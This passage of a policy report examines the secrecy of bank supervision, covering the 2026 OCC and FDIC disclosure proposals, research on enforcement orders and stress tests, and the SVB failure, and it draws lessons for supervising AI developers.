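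The OCC wants to delete the reference, which it says has discouraged banks from even asking for permission to share. The agency could still refer extraordinary cases to prosecutors and would keep its civil enforcement powers. Separate laws make it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority.

### Why keep examinations secret?

Courts have given two reasons for Exemption 8, and the OCC relies on both in its proposal. The main one is to prevent bank runs. If depositors learned that examiners had rated a bank 4, each would have a reason to withdraw money before the others did, even if most thought the bank was solvent, because a bank that has lent out most of its deposits cannot repay everyone at once. Publishing the rating could therefore destroy a bank that would otherwise have recovered.

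To prevent this, the agencies have to bar even healthy banks from disclosing their ratings. If disclosure were allowed, banks with a 1 would advertise it. Those with a 2 would follow, to show that they were not worse, and depositors would suspect that any bank that kept quiet had a poor rating.

The other reason for confidentiality is candour. Examiners depend on banks to volunteer problems, and banks depend on examiners to criticise them plainly. The OCC argues that both would hold back if they expected the public to read what they said. This would justify far more secrecy than the fear of runs does, since it applies to healthy banks and to minor exchanges. Examiners' power to compel a bank to hand over its records weakens the argument, but that power helps less when they do not know what to ask for.

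The argument that confidentiality encourages candour applies more easily to AI than the argument that it prevents runs. Customers may leave a developer they no longer trust, but they have no deposits to withdraw. The closest equivalent to a run is probably an attack that exploits a published weakness before the developer can fix it. That risk is a reason to delay publishing the details until the weakness is fixed, whereas bank ratings stay secret indefinitely.

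### What the 2026 proposals would change

The OCC says in its proposal that the present framework "over prioritizes confidentiality". It says the rules get in the way of ordinary business, such as merger talks, and make it harder for the public to hold the agency accountable. Most of the proposed changes address the obstacles to business. A bank could share CSI without approval in six situations, if this was necessary or appropriate for effective supervision.

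| Recipient | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Affiliates, meaning companies under common control with the bank | No specific safeguards |
| Service providers, such as consultants, lawyers and auditors | US company with a business need, a written contract and a confidentiality agreement; the bank keeps a log |
| Candidates for senior executive jobs | Confidentiality agreement and board approval; one candidate at a time for each post |
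| Potential merger partners | Good-faith talks and a confidentiality agreement; no more than three partners; no mention of CSI in the merger contract |
| A potential merger partner's consultants and lawyers | US-based; same conditions as for the partner |
| Non-profits, including trade associations | Confidentiality agreement; a specific, time-limited project to combine anonymised data from several banks |

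The proposal does not allow banks to make CSI public, although the ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that they would be able to "publicly share" it. Most of the proposal widens sharing among firms and their advisers. Everyone in the table except affiliates would have to sign an agreement that the OCC could enforce in court, and recipients could not pass the information on without permission. More people would still have access to CSI, which would increase the chance of a leak.

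The ban on mentioning CSI in a merger contract is meant to protect examiners. If a merger depended on a bank's next rating, both companies would have a reason to pressure the examiners who decide it. A supervisor of AI companies could face similar pressure if investors made their funding conditional on its findings.

Sharing with non-profits is the only one of the six that could lead to publication, and only anonymised, combined data could be published. A university could gather findings from many banks and publish the trends. A trade association could instead use the data to lobby for its members without publishing anything. Banks would choose whether to take part, so the data might over-represent those with a grievance against their examiners.

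The public would gain more from the OCC's plan for old records. The OCC would release records at least 25 years old in response to FOIA requests, unless an exemption applied and there was also good cause to withhold the record, such as personal information in it. The OCC reasons that by then most of the people involved will have left and the record will reveal little about the bank's present condition. This would help historians, but a report written in 2026 would stay closed until 2051, far too late to question the examiners who wrote it.

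The OCC is considering quicker disclosure. It asks whether to publish ratings or matters requiring attention once they reach a certain age, perhaps in combined or anonymous form. It also asks how to reconcile its rules with what securities law requires banks to tell investors. Some commenters on the separate plan to revise CAMELS suggested publishing overall ratings after 90 or 180 days, according to Morgan Lewis.

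The FDIC published its own proposal on 30 June 2026, the first significant revision of its disclosure rules in about 30 years. The proposal would let banks share confidential information without approval with much the same recipients, and also with a shareholder who owns more than half of the voting stock. It has no exception for non-profits, although the FDIC asks whether it should allow sharing for combined analysis. In other cases, officials would decide whether there was "good cause" to disclose by considering eight factors, including the recipient's intended use, trade secrets and any risk to financial stability.

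The two agencies also differ on who could share information. The FDIC would let a bank's parent company share it on the same terms as the bank. The OCC is still considering this but left it out of its proposal because it does not supervise parent companies and would find it harder to check that they met the conditions. The FDIC would also let banks disclose information in records more than 25 years old, such as their own examination reports, without waiting for a request. Privacy and trade secret laws would still apply, and the FDIC could tell a bank not to disclose the information.

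Neither agency appeared to have finalized its proposal by early December 2026. Comments on both were due by 5 October, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026). Until a final rule takes effect, banks must follow the older, stricter rules.

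## What has secrecy in bank supervision gained and cost?

The secrecy of bank examinations matters only if examiners learn things that investors and depositors do not already know. Otherwise, publishing the results could not start a run and would not improve anyone's judgement of the bank. Economists have tested whether examiners learn such things by comparing confidential ratings with market prices. They have also studied what happened after 1989, when Congress made supervisors publish their formal orders.

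### Do examiners know more than investors?

*The information content of bank examinations* (Berger and Davies, 1998) examined how banks' share prices moved around examinations. An examination could affect the price by confirming that a bank's books were honest, by making investors expect supervisors to force changes, or by uncovering facts that only insiders had known. In the 1994 working paper, confirming the books had roughly no effect on the price, and the expectation of forced changes had fairly little. But share prices tended to fall after examiners downgraded a bank, even though the rating was secret, and did not move after an upgrade. Berger and Davies suspected that some of the bad news reached investors through the bank's next quarterly report.

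DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues (1998), in *The Informational Advantage of Specialized Monitors*, measured the examiners' advantage more directly. They predicted the ratings that 1,079 national banks received between 1986 and 1995 from public figures such as profits, debts and overdue loans, and were right 79% of the time. They treated the gap between the actual and predicted ratings as the examiners' private information. If the public figures predicted a 2 and the examiners gave a 3, the examiners had one point of bad news. They then tested whether this gap predicted changes in the extra interest investors demanded to hold the debt of 61 parent companies.

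Bad news from an examination in the previous four months predicted a higher interest premium up to nine months later. An increase of one standard deviation in bad news was associated with a premium about 0.28 percentage points higher in the same quarter, or 13% of the average premium. Good news did not predict a change in the premium, probably because banks announce it themselves.

Examiners were therefore ahead of professional investors, even at large banks that analysts follow closely. But their lead did not last long, since bad news more than 180 days old no longer predicted later changes in the premium. A rating published after 180 days, as some commenters have suggested, would probably give investors little new information. The delay makes publication less dangerous, and outsiders could still judge the examiners' work.

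All of these ratings were secret when examiners gave them, so the studies cannot show how good the ratings would have been if banks had expected them to be published. Banks might then have been less open with examiners, a problem DeYoung and colleagues raise.

### What happened when Congress made orders public

In 1985 the FDIC proposed to publish its enforcement actions against banks. Banks warned that this would cause runs, and only 57 of the 768 comment letters supported the plan (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2019, *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions*). The plan stalled, but in 1989, during a severe banking crisis, Congress required publication. The law covered cease and desist orders but not "written agreements", so a bank could avoid publication by negotiating for a written agreement instead. Congress closed this loophole in 1990.

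Jordan, Peek and Rosengren (1999), in *The Impact of Greater Bank Disclosure Amidst a Banking Crisis*, studied what happened to 35 parent companies that announced a formal order between 1989 and 1994. Their study comes close to testing the effect of publishing the worst ratings, because investors who heard about an order could guess the bank's rating. From 1980 to 1995, 89% of the FDIC's formal orders on safety and soundness went to banks with one of the two lowest ratings.

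The companies' shares fell by about 5% over three days, after adjusting for market movements. Their total deposits fell by an average of 1.7% in the quarter of the announcement. Large fixed-term deposits, whose owners had more to lose, fell by 10.3%. The runs that banks had predicted did not happen, in part because most small depositors were insured and had little reason to leave.

Investors also seem to have read the orders with some care. Shares fell by 8.4% at four companies that had reported no quarterly losses in the previous year, but by only 1.4% at nine that had already reported three. When Bank of Boston announced the first order in New England, shares fell by about 6% at the one-third of the region's banks with the most commercial property loans and hardly moved at the one-third with the fewest.

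*Do depositors care about enforcement actions?* reached a similar conclusion from 87 Federal Reserve announcements. Banks under an order had no unusual withdrawals compared with similar banks.

This evidence is more reassuring about typical banks than about exceptional ones. Jordan and colleagues left out four companies that were probably among the weakest, with shares already below $2. A sample of 35 could also easily miss a rare disaster, and a run on one very large bank could do more damage than calm at dozens of others would prevent.

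Publication changed the supervisors as well. In *Observing Enforcement* (2022), Kleymenova and Tomy compared published orders with the secret ones that came before them. They identified the secret orders from the notices that ended them. Supervisors had to publish these notices after 1989, and each one showed which bank had received the order and when. They found that once the public could see orders, supervisors issued more of them, acted sooner and relied more on figures that anyone could check.

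The change was larger in counties with higher news circulation, which suggests that supervisors were protecting their own reputations. According to a summary by Chicago Booth, the business school where Tomy works, a 2020 draft found that supervisors in those counties were 40% more likely to issue an order than before and intervened 31% faster. The orders also became 46% longer and harder to read, with more boilerplate.

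In the 2021 version, banks with published orders improved their capital and the quality of their loans but lost uninsured deposits, especially if the news covered the order. In the 2020 draft, these banks were 36% to 45% more likely to fail than banks with secret orders, and they failed almost nine months sooner.

Whether that is harmful depends on the bank. Closing an insolvent bank nine months earlier saves money for the deposit insurance fund, but closing a bank that could have recovered does harm. The comparison may also exaggerate the difference. A bank that failed under a secret order might never have received a notice ending the order, so the early sample could contain too many survivors. Kleymenova and Tomy reduced this problem by adding some orders from 1983 and 1984 that they found in the National Archives. The 1989 law also changed much else in banking, but their results held when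 they checked the main alternative explanations.

Nobody has run the same test on routine ratings or private demands for correction, which make up most of what supervisors keep secret. Publishing an examiner's first suspicions could have quite different effects from publishing an order, which comes after the supervisor has reached a firm conclusion and the bank has had a chance to argue its case.

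### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) lent to technology companies and held their deposits, most of which were too large for insurance to cover fully. Its assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced it had sold some investments and needed to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected another $100 billion to follow. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

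The Federal Reserve had been its main federal supervisor. In April 2023 it published a review by staff who had not supervised the bank, along with examination reports and letters that would normally have stayed secret. The review's *Preface* (2023) warns that the staff had only about seven weeks and the benefit of hindsight. Even so, it gives outsiders a rare chance to compare what supervisors knew with what they did:

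- **2020 and 2021.** Examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed the risk of rising interest rates, but issued no formal finding.
- **November 2021.** Supervisors issued six findings on liquidity, the bank's ability to meet withdrawals. These covered its emergency funding plan and its internal stress tests, among other things. Its liquidity rating remained satisfactory.
- **May 2022.** Supervisors found the board, the internal auditors and the risk-management programme ineffective.
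- **August 2022.** They lowered the bank's overall CAMELS rating for the first time, according to the central bank's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG (2023)).
- **November 2022.** They issued their first formal finding on interest rate risk and planned another downgrade. The bank failed before they had finished it.

SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, not counting those on consumer protection. The Federal Reserve lists them all. About half concern computer systems, data and outside suppliers, and only one concerns interest rates. If supervisors had published the whole list, readers might have learned more about the bank's computer security than about its interest-rate risk.

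Supervisors were slow for several reasons. In *Key Takeaways*, the review's summary, the Federal Reserve blames a habit of gathering more evidence and seeking consensus before acting. SVB had also moved in 2021 from the team for mid-sized banks to the one for large banks, and its old ratings made the new team assume it was well run. Staff told the reviewers they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. In 2021 supervisors warned SVB to expect a memorandum of understanding about its technology, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not support it.

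Internal oversight did not correct this. The Federal Reserve Board in Washington graded the San Francisco Fed's supervision every year, and from 2019 to 2022 it gave the relevant programmes only grades of "Strong" or "Effective".

Outsiders could have learned a good deal about SVB's risks from its public financial reports, which showed its rapid growth, its reliance on uninsured deposits and the falling market value of its bonds. The reports did not show that the bank had failed its own liquidity stress tests, or that it had changed its assumptions to make its risks look smaller. Outsiders also could not have known that supervisors had found the board ineffective about nine months before the collapse. Shareholders elect the board, so they would have found this useful.

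### Would publication have brought the run forward?

Publishing the findings might have caused the same run earlier. SVB's depositors fled within a day of the bank's own announcement, and an official warning could have had the same effect. Conditions had also changed since the calm of the early 1990s. *The Evolution of Banking in the 21st Century*, by Hanson, Ivashina and colleagues, documents large growth in uninsured deposits over the past quarter-century. The same researchers say in Axios' *Here's how to prevent the next bank run* (2024) that technology and social media have made runs faster and more violent.

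A study of the 2023 runs, quoted in Complex Systems' *The banking crisis, two years later*, found that many banks as weak as those that had runs did not have one, and that publicly traded banks were over-represented among those that did. This suggests that depositors react partly to what they expect other depositors to do, and a published rating would give them all the same signal at once. On the other hand, *Deposit Inflows and Outflows in Failing Banks* (Martin, Puri and Ufier, 2018) used daily records from one distressed bank and found that new insured deposits largely replaced the uninsured ones that left after bad regulatory news. But a bank needs time to attract new deposits, and SVB had almost no time.

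The answer probably depends on the date. In November 2021 interest rates were still close to zero, so SVB could have sold bonds to repay worried depositors without taking heavy losses. Publishing the six liquidity findings then might have driven away some customers and forced the bank to fix its emergency plan. A year later the bonds had lost much of their value, and publication could well have destroyed the bank. Secrecy can therefore become harder to end over time, because the danger of revealing a hidden problem grows as the problem does.

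### The recordings from the New York Fed

More troublingly, secrecy may hide supervisors who do not want to confront a bank. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, worked inside the investment bank Goldman Sachs as an examiner for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York from November 2011 to May 2012. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of audio, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made public in September 2014.

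ThinkAdvisor's *‘Regulatory Capture’ by Wall Street Caught on Tape?* (2014) describes one recording in which Segarra's boss repeatedly pressed her to back down from a negative finding about Goldman. In another, officials discussed a Goldman transaction that one of them called "legal but shady", according to WILL's *Former Fed Bank Examiner Says Secret Tapes Show Fed Leniency*. The New York Fed dismissed Segarra after seven months. She sued, claiming her superiors had retaliated against her for standing by the finding. In a statement quoted by PBS, the New York Fed said it had dismissed her entirely because of her performance, not because she had raised concerns about any institution.

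The recordings do not establish why Segarra lost her job. They cover one examiner and one bank, and a manager who challenges a finding may be doing the job properly. But the suspicion of deference also rests on a 2009 Federal Reserve report, initially kept secret, that described extensive capture, with long discussions of risk that rarely led to action (ProPublica's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014)).

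The stronger evidence is the change in supervisors' behaviour after 1989. If they had already been acting as often and as early as they thought right, publicity should have made little difference, and the number of newspapers circulating in the county should not have mattered. Some of the extra orders may have been for show, because fear of bad headlines can make a supervisor too harsh as well as too timid.

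Outsiders still have to rely mostly on formal orders, and there are now fewer of them. Researchers at the Brookings Institution found that enforcement actions by the Federal Reserve had fallen by more than 58% since 2017, Banking Dive reported. They see SVB as a warning about lax supervision. Fewer orders could also mean that banks are better run, but outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because examination reports are confidential.

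### Which of these reasons apply to AI developers?

Banks have kept a lot secret because they fear panic withdrawals, or runs. AI developers worry instead that someone might misuse what they publish, steal a model or copy their methods. These concerns are serious, but they justify less secrecy than the fear of runs does, because almost any bad news can start a run, while only some kinds would help someone misuse, steal or copy a developer's work.

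A hacker could have used supervisors' findings about SVB's weak access controls and unrepaired software, and could use similar findings about an AI developer. The three findings from May 2022, on the board, the auditors and risk management, would not have helped anyone break in. The reason to hide findings like these at a bank is that depositors might leave. An AI developer has no depositors, so it cannot use that argument to hide an ineffective board, or a safety test that it promised to run before releasing a model and then skipped.

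| What a supervisor might record | Main reason for secrecy at a bank | Main reason at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffective board or internal audit | Withdrawals | Candour only |
| Broken promise to fix or test something | Withdrawals | Candour only, unless it exposes a safeguard that still doesn't work |
| Weak access controls | Hacking | Theft of the weights |
| Prompts that draw out help with weapons | No equivalent | Misuse |
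| Business methods | Copying by competitors | Copying by competitors |
| Frank remarks in interviews | Candour | Candour |

Shareholders in an AI developer cannot demand their money back from the company, as depositors can from a bank. A developer might still argue that a damning report could cause its own version of a run by scaring off the investors it needs, since frontier AI is expensive. But if badly run companies have to pay more for capital, they have an incentive to improve. The 5% fall in bank shares that Jordan and colleagues found lost the owners money, but it is hardly a reason to keep information from them.

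Some cases are harder. A report that a developer's security team is too small reveals something about its governance, but attackers can also learn from it that this may be a good time to try. Delaying publication is usually enough in such cases. Anthropic, for example, disclosed the long gap in its biological filters about four months after it ended, when the news was of little use to anyone who wanted to exploit it.

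Encouraging candour is the reason for secrecy that banks and AI developers share, but there is surprisingly little evidence on whether secrecy achieves it. None of these studies measured what companies tell their examiners. The closest evidence is that supervisors' orders contained more boilerplate once they were public, which suggests that supervisors write more guardedly for a wider audience. Yet confidentiality did not produce much candour at SVB, where managers failed to give even their own board adequate information about risks.

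The argument for secrecy is also stronger for some documents than for others. An engineer who admits to a worry in an interview, or an examiner who writes down a hunch, may well need privacy. There is less reason to withhold a settled finding that the company has had time to dispute and correct. Bank regulators already make this distinction when they publish a final order but keep the draft confidential.

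The bank studies also support part of the case for having supervisors for AI developers. Examiners knew more than investors even about banks that teams of analysts followed, and no analyst can follow a model that a company uses only internally. Wills argues that supervisors could learn of new abilities before a company announces them and see how it uses AI in its own work. They could also pass good safety practices from one developer to another. Companies would have a reason to cooperate if openness could earn them lighter oversight. Much of this would be difficult if everything a supervisor saw became public.

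Wills acknowledges that, besides the risks of capture, arbitrary decisions and hacking, supervisors under this model could use their powers too aggressively and hold back useful innovation, or their remit could spread until they neglect the worst risks. Common remedies for capture include moving examiners between companies every few years, making them wait before they take a job in the industry, and having other officials review their work. Other officials did review the work of SVB's supervisors, and gave it good marks.

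An AI supervisor would also be more likely than bank examiners to make honest mistakes. Bank examiners have had generations to learn to recognize a bad loan, and they still misjudged SVB. There is no comparable agreement on how to measure whether a frontier model is safe, so an AI supervisor would have a greater need for outsiders who can check its conclusions.

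## What happened when bank stress-test results were published?

American supervisors keep a bank's ratings secret, but in 2009 they began publishing stress-test results for each of the largest banks, including whether it would have enough capital. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners, so it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders do. The first American test probably helped calm a panic. European supervisors published results from their own tests in 2010 and 2011, and passed two banks that governments had to rescue within months.

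### The American test of 2009

In early 2009 investors could not tell which large banks were sound, and many were unwilling to lend to any of them. In February the government announced that it would test the 19 largest bank holding companies at the same time. Together they held two-thirds of the assets in the American banking system. More than 150 examiners and analysts worked on the test over ten weeks, according to *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Bernanke, 2009), a speech by the Federal Reserve's chairman at the time.

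Each company first estimated its own losses and income for 2009 and 2010 under two scenarios. In the harsher one, the economy shrank by 3.3% in 2009 and did not grow in 2010, house prices fell another 22% and unemployment reached 8.9% (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010, *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*). Examiners challenged these estimates, compared them across companies and checked them against models of their own. They then calculated how much more common equity, the capital that ordinary shareholders provide, each company needed immediately. The target was to end 2010 with common equity of at least 4% of assets, counting riskier assets more heavily. Nearly every company met a separate 6% target for a broader measure of capital.

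Regulators published the method on 24 April and the results on 7 May. The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) gives each company's estimated losses on the main types of loans and securities, the income and reserves that could absorb them, and the extra capital it needed. The companies' examination ratings and the details of individual loans stayed secret.

Total losses in the harsher scenario came to about $600 billion. Banks would lose 9.1% of their loans over two years, a higher rate than in any two-year period since 1920. Ten companies needed another $185 billion in capital, measured from the end of 2008. By May they had covered $110 billion, mainly by selling assets and restructuring their capital, leaving $75 billion. Bank of America had the largest remaining gap, at $33.9 billion, and PNC the smallest, at $0.6 billion.

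Officials had reason to fear publishing the results. According to *Stress tests and efficient stable banking* (Moreno and Takalo, 2024), disclosure calms markets only if the news is better than investors expected, and worse news may cause a panic. But withholding a bank's result was also risky, because investors would have assumed the worst about that bank. Some analysts expected a whitewash, while others expected the government to use the results to nationalise weak banks, which could have wiped out their shareholders.

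The government dealt with the first of these fears before it had any results. In late February, Bernanke told Congress that he saw no reason to nationalise a bank unnecessarily, and the Treasury published the terms on which it would provide capital. A company with a capital shortfall would have 30 days to write a plan and six months to carry it out. The Treasury had made what Bernanke called a "firm commitment" to supply any capital that the company could not raise privately. A published shortfall therefore did not mean that a bank was about to fail, because investors knew that the bank would get the capital it needed.

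In the end the Treasury had to provide very little. *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2015) reports that the ten companies, together with several that had no gap, raised $100 billion in common equity. Only one, Ally Financial (then called GMAC), used the Treasury's offer.

### What moved investors in 2009

Economists usually measure the effect of an announcement with an event study. They estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, then measure how far the shares depart from that pattern around the announcement. They call this difference an abnormal return. Peristiani and colleagues did this for the 18 tested companies with publicly traded shares, using the year to June 2007 as the baseline. They looked at three-day periods around four events: the first announcement of the test, the clarification in late February,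 the publication of the method, and the results.

The first announcement had no consistent effect. During the clarification, shares in the nine companies that later turned out to have gaps rose an average of 25% more than the market would explain, or 17% when weighted by company size. Shares in the other nine barely moved. Investors had therefore mostly worked out which companies were weak more than two months before the results came out.

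When the results came out, shares in the companies with capital gaps rose again, by 13% on average. One explanation is that analysts had expected a total gap of between $100 billion and $200 billion, and the remaining gap was only $75 billion. Peristiani and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing companies. They had no direct measure of the gap that investors expected at each company, so they used its share price rise in February as a substitute, reasoning that the clarification helped a company only if investors thought the company was weak. After they allowed for these expectations, shares in companies with larger gaps did worse in May. They concluded that investors had known which companies were short of capital but not by how much.

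That conclusion rests on 18 companies and an indirect measure of expectations. Shares in fragile companies also tend to jump on any good news, which could explain part of the pattern. The finding about the clarification is more robust, because the price of insurance against default by the weak companies fell at the same time. Bondholders had little reason to care how much new shares would dilute the old ones, so they were probably relieved that the government would not seize the banks. The largest price movement of the four events came when officials explained, before any results were out, what they would do about a bad one.

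### The European tests of 2010 and 2011

In July 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors published results for 91 banks. Only seven failed, and together they needed €3.5 billion in capital, while estimated losses across all the banks were €566 billion, according to Retail Banker International's *Just 7 of 91 European banks failed*. The capital needed was about 0.6% of the estimated losses, compared with 31% in the American test before the companies took any action. The comparison is rough because the banks started with different amounts of capital, and the committee attributed part of the good result to continuing government support, as euinside reported.

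Allied Irish Banks was among those that passed. The Irish government had to rescue it within months.

The newly created European Banking Authority (EBA) ran the 2011 test and set a pass mark of 5% for the strictest measure of capital. Based on their balance sheets at the end of 2010, 20 banks would have fallen below it, by a total of €27 billion. But the EBA also counted capital raised by the end of April 2011, and many banks had hurried to raise it. When the results were published in July, only eight banks failed, by a total of €2.5 billion. The prospect of publication had therefore prompted banks to raise capital before anyone saw their results. A study of share prices in July would miss this benefit.

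Investors were still unimpressed, and European bank shares fell to their lowest level in two years on the next trading day, according to Insurance Journal's *Stress Test Puts Banks’ Euro Zone Debt in Spotlight* (2011). The main complaint was that the test assumed too little damage from the debt of countries such as Greece. *Capital Market Consequences of EU Bank Stress Tests* (Ellahie, 2012) reports that JP Morgan analysts noted that the scenario reduced the value of government bonds only if banks held them for trading. Banks that planned to keep their bonds could leave them at full value. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed the test in July and needed a government rescue in October.

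By Ellahie's count, the number of published data points rose from 142 in the previous test to 3,200 in the 2011 test, including each bank's lending to governments, companies and households in each country. This was a major advantage because analysts who thought the scenario too mild could use the figures to run a harsher one. Insurance Journal reported that a realistic assumption about government bonds would add at least €40 billion to the capital banks needed, 16 times the official shortfall.

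Petrella and Resti (2013), in *Supervisors as Information Producers*, tested whether investors used the published results. They considered two explanations for any reaction in share prices. Investors might have valued only the detailed figures on banks' existing holdings, in which case supervisors could publish those figures and keep their simulations private. Or they might have valued the simulations, which show how a bank would fare in a downturn. Bianchi, in *The Reasons Why the 2011 Stress Tests Did Work*, says that the sample was 96 European banks and that tested banks performed strikingly differently from untested ones.

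Petrella and Resti found evidence for both explanations. Abnormal returns were related both to the detailed figures and to measures of each bank's vulnerability in the simulated downturn. A bank's holdings of government debt seemed to matter when considered alone, but not after Petrella and Resti accounted for other characteristics. Unlike American investors in 2009, European investors had not been able to predict the results.

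Investors can learn from a stress test without being reassured by it. Ellahie compared tested banks with similar untested companies. After the 2011 results, the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed for the tested banks' shares and bonds, a sign that some traders no longer knew much more than others. But option prices implied that investors had become less certain what the banks were worth. Ellahie could not determine whether uncertainty rose because the test was too imprecise or because the debt crisis was getting worse.

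Candelon and Sy (2015), in *How Did Markets React to Stress Tests?*, compared American and European tests from 2009 to 2013. The 2011 test was the only European one that caused tested banks' share prices to fall significantly. They suggest that how authorities govern a test can matter more to investors than how much data they publish or how high they set the pass mark.

One such difference was that the American government had promised money in advance to any of the 19 companies that needed it, while the EBA could only recommend that national supervisors make sure weak banks took action. It did so after publishing the 2011 results, according to EBA (2012). Several of the governments that might have had to rescue a bank were themselves struggling to borrow.

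### What happened when publication became routine

In March 2011 the Federal Reserve described its new annual review of large banks' capital without giving individual banks' results, although some banks then revealed that it had objected to their capital plans. It published individual banks' results from 2012, and from 2013 it also said which plans it had rejected and why. If it rejected a bank's plan, the bank could pay shareholders only what the Federal Reserve allowed.

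Flannery and colleagues studied nine stress-test announcements between 2009 and 2015. They thought earlier event studies had produced mixed results because gains and losses can cancel out in an average. If one bank's shares rise by 3% on its results and another's fall by 3%, the average is zero, even though investors learned something about both. The researchers therefore measured the size of each movement and ignored its direction.

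By this measure, shares in tested banks moved by an average of 2.75% over three days, significantly more than usual, and they moved more than usual at all nine announcements. Trading also increased. The effect was greater for banks that relied more on borrowed money or had suffered heavier losses in the financial crisis. Outsiders would have had more to learn about these banks. Shares in large untested banks moved too, especially if they normally rose and fell with those of tested banks, so investors also learned about the industry as a whole from the results. However, the market for insurance against default reacted significantly only in 2009.

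These studies show that investors found the results informative, but not that publication made banks safer. Federal Reserve staff calculate that common equity at the tested banks has risen by over $1 trillion since 2009 and has more than doubled relative to their assets (Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*). But legislators and regulators also raised capital requirements over the same period, and banks would have had to meet those even if the results had stayed secret.

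### How more information can do harm

Economists have a more fundamental objection to publication, which applies even if the results are accurate and nobody panics. Suppose that a hundred households each own a house worth $300,000, and they know that exactly one of the houses will burn down this year, but not which one. Each household will pay $3,000 into a fund that compensates the unlucky one. If somebody publishes the address before they contribute, 99 households will keep their money and one will lose its home without compensation. Disclosure can therefore destroy insurance that was possible only because people did not know who would need it. This is called the Hirshleifer effect, after a 1971 paper by the economist Jack Hirshleifer.

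The example assumes the fire is inevitable. If the owner could use the warning to fix the wiring, publishing the address would save the house.

Banks insure one another in a similar way by lending to whichever of them is short of cash. A bank may be willing to do this while it doesn't know who will need help, but it will refuse to lend to a bank that supervisors have just identified as weak. Flannery and colleagues summarise the concerns Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra raised in their 2014 review of the theory on stress-test disclosure. Goldstein and Sapra think the loss of insurance matters most in normal times, when few banks are weak and lending between banks works well. In a crisis, that lending has often stopped already, so disclosure can do less damage to it.

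They raise two other dangers. Traders may stop doing their own research if an official verdict is available, which would make share prices less informative, including to supervisors who watch them for signs of trouble. Managers may also choose loans that do well in the test over loans that are better for the bank, and may get better at this as they learn what to expect from the test.

Flannery and colleagues looked for all three harms in the American data and found little sign of any. Tested banks did not borrow less from other banks or lend less to them, and did not significantly change their mix of loans in response to the results. The original group of tested banks gained about four more analysts each than other large banks did, and the analysts' forecasts did not get worse. However, most of the announcements came in fairly calm years when few banks failed the test. The data also showed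 only broad categories of loans, so a bank's move into riskier loans within a category could have gone undetected.

The effect of publishing results on risk-taking may depend on how hard banks compete. *Stress test precision and bank competition* presents a theoretical model in which banks in a competitive market choose riskier assets as the test becomes more precise, although investors' money also goes to better uses. In the model, banks that face little competition choose safer assets and are most stable if the test reveals little.

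Experts still disagree about whether supervisors should publish results in normal times. Bernanke argued in 2013 that the results are valuable even outside a crisis, and Sahin, de Haan and Neretina (2020) contrast his view with Goldstein and Sapra's. The European Central Bank (2022) studied later European tests and concluded that they help to discipline banks and restore confidence, especially when uncertainty is high.

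### When a vague result saves more banks

Goldstein and Yaron Leitner modeled the trade-off formally in *Stress tests and information disclosure* (2018). A bank can insure itself by selling its risky assets to investors, who pay what they expect the assets to be worth. If the price is high enough, the bank can keep operating. The regulator knows more than the investors and has to decide how much to tell them. Depending on the circumstances, it may do best to reveal everything, nothing or only part.

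A simplified version shows why. Suppose there are 100 banks, each worth either 1.3 (good) or 0.7 (bad). Investors will fund a bank only if they expect it to be worth at least 1. They know how many banks are good, but only the supervisor knows which ones.

If 60 of the 100 banks are good, the average value is 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 1.06. If the supervisor publishes nothing, investors treat every bank as average and fund them all. If it publishes every result, the 40 bad banks lose their funding.

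If only 40 of the 100 banks are good, the average falls to 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.94. If no results are published, investors then abandon all 100, including the 40 good ones. Publishing every result saves those 40.

The supervisor can save still more banks by publishing less precise results. A good bank is worth 0.3 more than investors require and a bad one 0.3 less, so one good bank can offset one bad one. The supervisor can give a "pass" to all 40 good banks and to 40 of the 60 bad ones, chosen at random. Investors know that a bank with a pass is equally likely to be good or bad, so they expect it to be worth 1, the minimum they require. They fund all 80 banks that pass, and only the other 20 fail.

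| Good banks out of 100 | What the supervisor publishes | Banks that keep their funding |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Nothing | 100 |
| 60 | Every result | 60 |
| 40 | Nothing | 0 |
| 40 | Every result | 40 |
| 40 | A pass for all good banks and two-thirds of bad ones | 80 |

This fits Goldstein and Sapra's view that disclosure does more harm in good times than in bad ones. It also shows how officials could defend a lenient test, since investors who know the rule are not misled on average.

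The objection is that each investor funds a particular bank, not the average of those that passed. Those who fund the 40 bad banks that passed each pay 1 for something the supervisor knows is worth 0.7, and they would refuse if they knew it too. The model also counts every funded bank as a success, even though a bank worth 0.7 should perhaps close.

The arrangement is also fragile, because it depends on investors believing that the supervisor follows the rule. If they suspected it of passing 45 bad banks instead of 40, the 85 banks with a pass would be worth an average of 0.98, and all of them would lose their funding. Investors know that a supervisor under political pressure would be tempted to pass a few more bad banks. *Bayesian Persuasion By Stress Test Disclosure*, another theoretical paper, argues that supervisors can benefit the public by committing to disclose their method together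 with the result, but it seems unlikely that an official would announce in advance that two-thirds of the bad banks will pass.

Good banks could also undermine the arrangement by disclosing their finances to prove their quality. A bank worth 1.3 has a reason to do this because it gains little from a label that makes investors value it at 1. If ten of the good banks did so, the other 70 that passed would be worth an average of 0.96, and investors would abandon them.

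Allied Irish and Dexia both passed European stress tests and then needed rescues, which gave investors reason to discount other banks' passes too. Nobody has shown that supervisors passed either bank to protect it, and a mild test scenario is enough to explain both results.

### What carries over to AI safety results

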